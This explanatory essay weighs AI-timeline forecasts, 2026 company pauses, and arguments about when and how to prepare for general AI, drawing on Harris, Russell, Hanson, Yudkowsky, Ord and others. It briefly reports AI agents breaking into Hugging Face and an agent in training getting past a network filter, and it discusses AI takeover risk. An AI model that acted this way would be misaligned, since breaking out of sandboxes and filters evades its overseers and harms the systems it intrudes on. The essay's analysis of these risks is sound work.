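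The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, expects a loop in which AI speeds up AI research to take hold within two to ten years. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to play a gradually larger part in research. In a reply to them, the AI Futures Project agreed that there would be no sudden jump, and compared its forecast to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but steep. Both sides therefore predict a gradual start, but they disagree about how sharply progress will accelerate.

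### Is there a brake to pull?

Two leading companies briefly slowed their AI development in 2026, though Harris had thought nobody could slow AI down. He said in his talk that the train had already left the station and that there was "no brake to pull".

After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic also had incidents and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI stopped again in September after an agent in training got past a network filter. The Press Trust of India reported that it also paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. Reuters reported that it had shelved the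 release of GPT-6.1 Astra, though GPT-6.2 has since come out.

Local opposition has also slowed AI, without anyone planning to control its pace. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026. They think political barriers could stop even a self-sustaining acceleration.

The company pauses were too short to move the date much. At four months per doubling, a two-week pause delays progress by about a ninth of a doubling. When only one company pauses, the first general AI may be delayed by less than the length of the pause. If the leader stops for a year and a rival is six months behind, the rival catches up halfway through the pause, so the first general AI is delayed by six months at most.

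Dario Amodei has called for "an extra year or two". Developers could provide even the two years by returning to roughly the pace of 2019 to 2025. At the present pace, AI would reach a task horizon of one working year about 28 months after spring 2026. A doubling time of 5.7 months would add a year to that wait, and a doubling time of 7.4 months, which is close to the trend METR first measured, would add two.

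AI companies would have to slow down together. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI and agreed with the wider aim. Neither company promised to slow down on its own. In February, Semafor had reported that Anthropic had weakened its commitment to pause and would no longer stop for lack of safeguards unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

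The US government doesn't want a pause. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes". He and six technology companies then signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary. The United States and China also agreed to hold talks on AI, which does not itself slow development but could eventually address the fear that a pause would hand the lead to the other side.

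Harris was wrong that there is no brake, since companies can stop training and have done so. But there has been no brake that works on all of them at once. Its absence is enough to support his expectation that AI will keep improving, but not the idea that no one can control how fast it improves.

The nearer the threshold for general AI is, the more today's rate determines when it arrives. In the table of doublings, the dates for a horizon of one working month lie within about three months of each other, whether progress speeds up or slows down. If general AI is that close, only a deliberate and widely shared slowdown would change the date much. For a horizon of a million working years, the dates range from about three years to 40, so today's rate of one doubling every four months does little to determine the date. It depends mainly on when a self-sustaining loop begins. If the shrinking doublings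 started a year later, that horizon would arrive about 11 months later. A deliberate slowdown would also have to come early, because by the time the horizon reached a working year, each further doubling would take less than two months, leaving little time to negotiate a treaty.

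## Is a distant date a reason to wait?

A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time well. Harris's second argument was that they were wasting the time they already had. He said the most common reason people give for not worrying about AI is that it is probably 50 or 100 years away. He called this "a total non sequitur", because nobody knows how long it will take "to create the conditions to do that safely".

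*Preparation time* is how long it takes to put in place what general AI needs to arrive safely. For Harris, this included politics as well as engineering. He wanted something like a Manhattan Project to work out how to avoid an arms race and build AI that serves human interests. He also expected economic upheaval even if the engineering went perfectly.

### Aliens and an overcrowded Mars

Harris borrowed an analogy from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In it, an alien civilisation sends a message that it will arrive in 50 years and people should get ready. Harris thought people would feel rather more urgency about this than they do about AI.

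Russell published an early version of the alien analogy with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014). In that version, the aliens announce that they will arrive in "a few decades", and the article asks whether people would just tell them to call when they get here. In Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, as described in Time's *Stuart Russell*, the aliens send an email giving 30 to 50 years' notice and get an out-of-office reply.

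As an example of the opposite attitude, Harris quoted "one researcher" as saying that worrying about AI safety is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. He almost certainly meant Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, although Ng seems to have put it differently. In a February 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from "turning evil" for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that Ng made the comparison with "killer robots" at a conference three months before Harris's talk. In a Quora answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng compared it with worrying about "AI evil superintelligence".

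Harris himself dismissed armies of malicious robots as a caricature, so he and Ng disagreed a little less than the quotation suggests. But Ng also wrote that he saw no realistic path to AI threatening humanity.

Ng had a better reason for not working on the problem than the one Harris attacked. He told Splinter that evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, so far off that he didn't know how to work on it productively. A commenter in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, a forum discussion of the interview ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), noticed that Ng's objection was partly that he saw no fruitful open problem. If nobody can do anything useful yet, it makes sense to wait, even if preparation will eventually take a long time.

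Russell replied to Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argued that when to start worrying depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to start work, because they couldn't know in advance how long the work would take. He also thought Ng's Mars comparison was misleading, because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending heavily on more capable AI. He thought a closer comparison would be a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

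### Arrival against preparation

What matters is the chance that general AI arrives before preparation is complete. Let *A* be the number of years until arrival, *P* the number of years that preparation takes and *s* the number of years people wait before they start. They are too late if

*A* < *s* + *P*

Both *A* and *P* are uncertain. Suppose general AI will arrive in 5, 20 or 50 years, each equally likely, and preparation will take 10 or 30 years, also equally likely. If neither affects the other, the six combinations are equally likely. The last column of the table shows what happens if something delays every arrival date by six years while preparation continues.

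| Arrival | Preparation | Start now | Start in 15 years | Start now, arrival six years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 10 years | too late | too late | in time |
| 5 years | 30 years | too late | too late | too late |
| 20 years | 10 years | in time | too late | in time |
| 20 years | 30 years | too late | too late | too late |
| 50 years | 10 years | in time | in time | in time |
| 50 years | 30 years | in time | in time | in time |
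| **Chance of being too late** | | **1/2** | **2/3** | **1/3** |

The average arrival date is 25 years away and the average preparation takes 20 years. Despite the five-year gap between these averages, even people who start today have only an even chance of being ready. As a commenter in the discussion of Ng's interview said, people can doubt that they have enough time without being confident that general AI is coming soon.

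Waiting 15 years changes the outcome in only one of the six combinations, the one where general AI arrives in 20 years and preparation takes ten. If it arrives in five years, an immediate start is already too late, and if it arrives in 50, there is time to wait. (In this example, people could even wait ten years at no cost, but only because it allows just three arrival dates. With a continuous range of dates, nearly every year of waiting would add some risk.)

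Delaying general AI helps as much as starting to prepare earlier by the same amount of time, provided that preparation continues during the delay. If a six-year delay also halted preparation for six years, the chance of being too late would stay at 1/2. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, so even with uninterrupted preparation they could not have helped unless people were about to finish preparing.

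The rate of AI progress also affects the chance of being too late. If progress were linear and half as fast, general AI would arrive in 10, 40 or 100 years, and that chance would fall from 1/2 to 1/6. It would also fall to 1/6 if people could prepare twice as fast, in 5 or 15 years. Harris proposed a Manhattan Project to speed up preparation, but by his own argument, slower progress towards general AI would help just as much.

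### When waiting would be harmless

Strictly speaking, Harris is right that a distant date alone does not justify waiting. It does if preparation will also be short or there will be good warning, although short preparation is not enough if people just pick a date to start. If preparation took three years and general AI arrived in five, people who had chosen to wait 15 years would be too late, even though they would have been ready had they started now.

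Suppose instead that people wait for a warning that always comes ten years before general AI arrives, or immediately if arrival is less than ten years away. If preparation is certain to take ten years, waiting works as well as starting today. Either way, people are too late only if general AI arrives in five years, which has a 1/3 chance. If preparation may take 30 years, as in the original example, people who wait have a 2/3 chance of being too late, compared with 1/2 for those who start today.

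The warning also has to be reliable. Suppose preparation takes ten years and the warning fails to come one time in five. If people never started without it, their chance of being too late would rise from 33% to 47%.

### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson estimated in 2012 that human-level AI was at least a century away. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he made the case for waiting. He agreed that AI would eventually deserve a good deal of attention, but he objected to putting in much of the effort before anyone knew what the systems would look like.

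He gave two general reasons to wait. People will know more later, and they will have more to spend if they save now. At 5% interest, $1 million set aside today would grow to about $11 million in 50 years. More money can't always make up for a late start, though. Rival governments may need years to trust each other enough to sign a treaty, however much they spend on diplomats.

Hanson also argued that useful safety work nearly always starts from a concrete design. Engineers planning a nuclear plant need to know where the pipes are so that they can consider everything that could break, alone or in pairs, and change the design accordingly. He added that most problems show up on a small scale first. Car crashes, for example, are frequent and local, so people could wait to see some before deciding how to prevent them. He doubted that AI would present many big problems that people had to anticipate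 and coordinate on before seeing any concrete sign of them.

To show how badly early work might go, he imagined asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. They could have founded a field of study, but it would have been useless for centuries. He made a similar comparison in *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020), a review of Russell's book, in response to Russell's asteroid analogy. The asteroid's date and effects are known, whereas he wrote that a warning about advanced AI is more like a warning in 1500 about the abstract possibility of nuclear weapons. He added that people will know much more a decade before advanced AI matters.

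He also worried that early alarm would use up the public's patience. Enthusiasts have said for 50 years that it is time to colonise space, so people may not listen when it finally is.

Even so, Hanson thought that ten people, or perhaps a hundred, should always be asking whether it was time to start, and he suggested a tracking system that could alert others when general AI was close. Russell gave a timeline of about eighty years and expected that several major breakthroughs were still needed. The two disagreed more about the size of the effort than about timing, since Russell wanted AI researchers to give up their standard practice of building machines that pursue a fixed objective.

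If Hanson was right that early work achieves nothing, the formula needs to change, because useful preparation cannot start until concrete designs exist. There would then be enough time only if preparation took less time than getting from the first concrete designs to general AI. Slowing progress after the designs appeared would help, but starting preparation earlier would not.

Hanson also answered the charge of a non sequitur by arguing that a distant date can be fairly certain. If progress consists of many small steps, the total time should not vary much, perhaps by 10% either way. General AI due in 200 years would then arrive in 180 to 220 years, and people could safely wait 150 years before starting a 30-year preparation. But if general AI depends on a single sudden breakthrough that is equally likely every year, an average wait of 200 years means a 0.5% chance that it arrives next year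 and about a 5% chance over the next decade. Hanson accepted that people would then have to start preparing early, but he thought a single breakthrough unlikely because most innovation, from locomotives to computer science, has come in small steps.

He was confident that general AI was distant partly because of his straight-line extrapolations, which have held up poorly. His argument about small steps is sounder, but small steps can come quickly, so gradual progress gives ten years' warning only if it takes at least ten years to reach general AI.

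### Why there may be no alarm

In his October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued against waiting for a signal. He began with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out a questionnaire. Five out of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, compared with only 10% for students sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

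Yudkowsky's explanation was that people try to seem calm because they don't want to look panicky, and then each person sees that everyone else is calm. A fire alarm solves this problem. It is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thought there would be plenty of signs that general AI was coming, but none that would let people act without fear of looking foolish.

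He gave several reasons:

- Even the leading experts can miss what is coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he helped achieve it. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.
- Arrival depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them.
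- Experts judge the distance by how hard the work is with present tools. He guessed that one computer science graduate could do in a week what the whole neural network community could barely do five years earlier.
- People can explain away any achievement. Some had named Go as something AI would master only near the end, but once it did, anyone could argue that Go had turned out to be easier than expected.

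At a conference, a panel of eminent researchers agreed that general AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one named emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything. Another said AI would not reach 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, a test of common sense on which the best result was then between 50 and 60%. A few months later, a paper reported about 70%. That was still below the forecast threshold, but Yudkowsky took the panel's silence to mean that they were confident without having a real model of progress.

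The historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because they are famous for being surprises. Yudkowsky admitted that people also said "fifty years" when it was true, but argued that the forecasters would have felt the same way in either case. A commenter on the essay compared this to rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20. The comparison fits the single breakthrough Hanson thought unlikely, but not the many small steps he expected, each of which brings the end visibly closer.

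Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, was more hopeful and proposed watching for "canaries", achievements that would show general AI was getting closer. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that this works only if there is ample time between those achievements and general AI. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that anyone who proposes an alarm should be asked how much notice it would give. Another pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they have practised since childhood, so governments and companies might respond better to a weak signal if they agreed beforehand on what to do.

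### The warning signs of 2025 and 2026

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* distinguishes a fire alarm, an achievement that people widely accept as a sign of imminent general AI, from a warning shot, such as an AI trying to break out of a laboratory. Several warning shots occurred in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

These incidents support part of Hanson's case. The trouble appeared in particular systems that engineers could examine, before it became irreversible, and the companies responded. Time horizons on METR's tasks also grew fairly steadily, without a single enormous jump. But by Hanson's standard, the time for waiting is largely over, because concrete designs exist and have already gone wrong, so engineers can analyse failures in the way he recommended. His comparison with the year 1000 no longer applies to much of the work.

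The warning from METR's 2025 chart has also been shorter than the decade he expected. It was less than two years if Greg Brockman is right that general AI has already arrived, and will be about seven if the Metaculus forecast of 2032 is right.

Yudkowsky was right that people would not agree on a sign that general AI was near. Critics explained away GPT-6 Astra's success at ARC-AGI-3 much as people had once explained away AI's success at chess and Go, and forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of general AI were still decades apart.

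Yudkowsky was less clearly right that embarrassment would keep people from calling general AI imminent until it was very close, and perhaps even then. By 2026 the heads of large companies were calling it imminent in public, and Dario Amodei was calling for a slower pace. Either general AI is very close or the embarrassment faded much earlier than Yudkowsky expected. If general AI arrives in 2050, people will have had more than twenty years to discuss it without looking foolish.

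However, open discussion has not produced agreement on what to do. A warning leads to preparation only among those who act on it, and some preparation, such as an agreement between rival companies or countries, cannot start until several of them act.

The signs should also change the numbers people use in the calculation. In the invented example, suppose someone ruled out arrival in 50 years because of the signs and considered 5 and 20 years equally likely. The chance of being too late would rise from 1/2 to 3/4 with an immediate start, and from 2/3 to certainty with a start in 15 years. If arrival were delayed by six years and people used that time to prepare, the chance with an immediate start would fall from 3/4 back to 1/2.

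## Dividing effort between early and late arrival

People who start preparing now have to decide which arrival dates to prepare for. If general AI were coming next year, a government would need emergency plans that its current staff could carry out, but if it were coming in 2045, there would be time to train specialists and negotiate treaties. In March 2026, Toby Ord argued in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that people should plan for the whole range of dates because nobody has enough evidence to pick one.

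### Why one date is not enough

Ord forecasts transformative AI, which he defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the speed of scientific and technological progress. This definition is stricter than most definitions of general AI, and he chose it because most preparation would have to take effect before such AI arrives. He puts the median arrival date at 2038, with an 80% chance of arrival between three and 100 years from now.

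He has two reasons for such a wide range. One is that well-informed people from different fields have disagreed about the date for years. When two equally informed experts disagree, Ord points out, the other one is closer to the truth half the time. Even someone who trusted their own judgement three times as much as a rival's would have to give the rival's dates a quarter of the weight. (Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions, though, so the spread of published dates exaggerates the uncertainty about any single threshold.)

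Ord's other reason is that individual forecasters are very unsure, including those known for early dates. When Ord wrote the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to after 2050. By July Kokotajlo had narrowed the range to between nine months and 14 years away, but the longest wait was still almost 19 times the shortest.

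Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Ord that month for 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, was wary of relying on these ranges. Kokotajlo's group has studied fast scenarios much more closely than slow ones, so the late end of its range may be little more than an allowance for error. Such an allowance is poor evidence for any particular late date, but it is still a reason not to plan only for an early one.

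Ord divided Kokotajlo's earlier forecast into US presidential terms. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the present term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

In the interview, Ord also said that a minister who hears that experts don't know the date may feel free to assume whichever one is convenient, and so plan badly. He compared the uncertainty to that facing a town near a volcano that might erupt within a year or not for ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the eruption comes soon, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the eruption comes later.

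He also warned against confusing the date when companies could build transformative AI with the date when they will. If they could build it in 2035 but a treaty holds them back until 2045, safety researchers have ten more years. Someone deciding whether to begin a slow research project needs the later date.

### Probability times leverage

A wide range of dates does not mean that every date deserves equal effort. The usual rule is to multiply two quantities:

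value of effort aimed at a date = probability of that date × what the effort would achieve if that date were right

William MacAskill and Mia Taylor call the second quantity *leverage* in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). A less likely date can deserve more effort than a more likely one if its leverage is high enough.

Suppose general AI has a 20% chance of arriving within five years and an 80% chance of arriving later. By the time it arrives, other people will have done 100 worker-years of preparation if it comes early and 1,000 if it comes late. Suppose also that work aimed at one date is useless for the other, and that increasing the total amount of preparation by 1% always helps by the same amount.

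| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 80% |
| Preparation by other people | 100 worker-years | 1,000 worker-years |
| Increase from one more worker-year | 1% | 0.1% |
| Probability × increase | 0.2% | 0.08% |

One more worker-year does two and a half times as much good if it goes towards early arrival, although late arrival is four times as likely. This advantage shrinks as more work goes towards early arrival. After 150 extra worker-years, the early total is 250, so one more adds only 0.4% and would do just as much good if it went towards late arrival. From then on, people should divide further effort in proportion to the probabilities, with one worker-year for early arrival to every four for late arrival.

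The rate of AI progress affects how effort should be divided by changing the probabilities of early and late arrival. If faster progress raised the chance of early arrival to 40%, and other people's plans stayed the same, the first 567 extra worker-years should go to early arrival, up from 150.

The assumption about equal percentages comes from *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015). Cotton-Barratt thought it reasonable when people have very little idea how hard a problem is. If a solution might take anywhere from 10 to 10,000 worker-years, going from 10 to 20 is about as likely to produce it as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The assumption would be wrong for a task of known size, such as inspecting a fixed number of data centres.

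### The case for early dates

The example favours preparing for early arrival because few people are ready for it. If general AI comes early, only people already working on the problem can help. Many others will have time to work on it if general AI comes late, and today's workers can return to it then.

Cotton-Barratt tried to measure this advantage with estimates from his colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. He counted arrival within 20 years as soon, and arrival in the following five decades as later. Their median estimates were:

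- AI was 0.22 times as likely to come soon as later.
- Present work was 1.5 times as well aimed at the early problem, because people can see nearby problems more clearly.
- The later problem would eventually receive ten times as much work.

Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so an extra unit of work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as one on the later problem. Individual estimates varied so much that using the lowest answer to every question would make early work about an eighth as valuable as later work, and using the highest would make it about 150 times as valuable.

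Cotton-Barratt counted arrival by 2035 as "soon". The 2026 Metaculus median for the first general AI system is October 2032, so anyone who accepts it must think arrival by 2035 is more likely than not. That alone would raise Cotton-Barratt's ratio from 3.3 to at least 15, although the amount of work on each problem has presumably changed too.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with much of Ord's essay but thought most people should still focus on early arrival. In a comment that Wiblin read out, he gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He thought that early arrival was more dangerous, so there would be more risk to reduce, and that it was easier to plan well for a world that had changed little. He also expected work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI came late, more than work aimed at late arrival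 would be useful if AI came early.

MacAskill and Taylor accept part of this last argument. Researchers who prepare for an early arrival form a community that can move on to other problems if general AI doesn't arrive early. But the two writers point out that delaying some of the preparation for a late arrival has drawbacks, because that work takes many years.

MacAskill and Taylor also add a consideration that Cotton-Barratt left out. Preventing an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, is worth more if people would go on to use their future well. Each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover if AI research became fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They thought it would be best with 2035, about 30 to 50% better than with 2027. A sudden early arrival makes it more likely that a handful of people will seize power. Their estimates for 2045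 were lower than for 2035, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments, especially China's, to have more influence by then.

By this reckoning, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI came in 2035 would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points if it came in 2027 to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start now probably meet this condition. They are less convinced that funders do, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well so quickly. This comparison leaves out how likely each date is, so a researcher with twice as much leverage in 2027 should still plan for 2035 if AI is more than twice as likely to arrive then.

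MacAskill and Taylor describe their figures as guesses and say that estimates made on another day could easily have favoured 2027. Their absolute scores for the same date differ by a factor of three to five. Taylor's score for 2045 also looks slightly too low, since the four probabilities behind it multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 in the note. They also say that people who work on one danger should consider what else has to go right for their work to matter, a point that depends less on the exact figures.

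### The case for late dates

Some kinds of work become much more valuable with time. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), compared the reasons for working sooner and later. He thought specialised research done decades ahead could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done close to the danger, because people might choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach. Other work is better done early:

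- *Course setting* means finding out which problems to work on. The sooner people leave a wrong course, the less effort they waste.
- *Self-improvement* covers training and better organisation, which pay off for as long as people can use them.
- *Growth* means using effort now to create more effort later. Ord thought an hour spent recruiting people early on could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

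He added, with less confidence, that some research has to go through many stages in order, so extra people cannot make up for a late start.

In 2014 Ord recommended emphasising these activities for about a decade and specialised research after that. The surveys he relied on put human-level AI at around 2040 or 2050. The decade is now over, and his own median for transformative AI is 2038, so his argument supports putting much more effort into specialised research than it did in 2014.

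Growth still matters if arrival is late. MacAskill and Taylor report that the effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of the work on AI risk, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At those rates it would be about two to six times as large after eight years and six to 55 times after 18. When Cotton-Barratt allowed for growth, his result reversed, and work on the later problem came out 50% more valuable than work on the early one, mainly because it would attract more work. He assumed that raising the total work done so far by 1% would keep it 1% higher forever. People had already done about three times as much work on the later problem, so an extra unit was a smaller percentage increase there, but the later problem's higher probability outweighed this.

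Ord gives examples of slow projects from his own career. In 2009 he and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. Ten years ago he had to ask Allan Dafoe what "AI governance" meant, and the field now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord chose these examples knowing they had succeeded, so they show how much slow projects can achieve but not how much they usually do.

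A slow project may also come too late. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect and that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving in that time. The book therefore keeps 80% of its expected value, so it is still the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quicker project.

This calculation leaves out the higher leverage of early work, as Ord acknowledged when he discussed Greenblatt's comment. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 if AI takes more than five years and 3 if it arrives sooner, while a slow project is worth nothing if AI arrives within five years. With a 20% chance of early arrival, the quick project is worth 1.4 on average, so the slow one must be worth at least 1.75 when it succeeds to match it. At Greenblatt's 50%, it must be worth at least 4. A tenfold payoff is enough in both cases, but a twofold payoff is enough only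 at 20%.

Ord guesses that about half of the people whose best option would take five to ten years to produce results should stick with it, even accounting for AI. He thinks fear of regret discourages some of them. An author whose manuscript was at the printer when transformative AI arrived would feel foolish, but that would not make the decision to write the book wrong. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt described the opposite fear, that people would avoid preparing for early AI because they might spend twenty years on work that later looked wasted.

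### Which measures suit which date

A measure suits an early arrival if people can finish it quickly with the tools, staff and institutions they already have.

| Suited to early arrival | Suited to late arrival | Useful on any date |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans for companies and governments | International treaties and major laws | Tracking how fast AI is improving |
| Tests for dangerous abilities before release | University courses and new research fields | Money that people can redirect |
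| Security against theft, break-ins and escaping AI agents | New methods of making AI safe | Political influence and trusted advisers |
| Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques | Supporting candidates for junior political office | Staff who can move between problems |

MacAskill and Taylor note that politicians can use junior posts to reach senior ones, but only if they have enough time. They also count building an AI safety community in China among the slower measures, partly because China is more likely to lead AI development if general AI comes late. For work on problems other than takeover, such as preventing coups carried out with AI, they tentatively recommend aiming at dates ten or more years away. Wiblin suggested an organisation devoted to what people should do when there is no work left for them. He knew of no such organisation and thought building one would take years.

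Treaties and laws are in the late column because they take a long time, but they would be no less necessary if general AI arrived early. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that once AI greatly speeds up change, people will have no time for long deliberation or trial and error. Diplomats therefore have to do the groundwork before anyone knows whether there will be time to finish. Ord makes a similar point about safety research. If governments one day become open to delaying superintelligence, they will be more likely to agree to a delay when someone has already made progress on a safer way to build it.

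Some measures help if AI arrives early but do harm if it arrives late. Restrictions on selling advanced chips to China make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up in the next few years. But they also encourage China to build its own chip industry, and by 2035 it will have had 13 years to do so. A government has to compare the benefit if AI arrives early with the harm if it arrives late, weighting each by the probability of that arrival time, because dividing the budget doesn't resolve this conflict.

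Measures aimed at a late arrival also have to work in a very different world. Ord notes that nine years before his essay there were no large language models. By 2035 other companies may lead the field, or governments may have taken it over, and high unemployment could make slowing AI popular with voters. He therefore advises against tailoring long-term plans to today's companies and politicians, or giving up principles to please them.

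### Spreading effort too thin

A critic could object that people who prepare for every date will do nothing well. Emergency planning and treaty campaigns need different skills, and a half-staffed campaign may achieve nothing. If each needed 80 people to succeed and only 100 were available, putting 50 on each would make both fail.

In that case the worked example no longer applies, because it assumed that even small additions help. An organisation with 100 people should choose one project, using the same rule of probability times leverage, and leave the other to someone else. Cotton-Barratt also leaned towards separate efforts for early and late arrival over a single strategy for both, because the two may call for quite different work. Ord likewise thinks individuals should do what suits their skills and position, while the wider community makes sure somebody prepares for each plausible date.

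But a community divides its work well only if its members know what the others are doing. Imagine ten groups with 150 worker-years each, all using the table in the worked example. Each would put all its effort into early arrival, for a total of 1,500 worker-years. If they had planned together, they would have spent 420 on early arrival and 1,080 on late arrival.

Ord suspects that people who work full-time on AI risk have gone from hedging against an early arrival to betting on one, though he admits this is hard to tell without knowing what everyone is working on. A funder could find out by asking the projects it supports which arrival dates they are preparing for. Ord believes that governments and most other institutions make a bigger mistake by doing too little to prepare for an early arrival.
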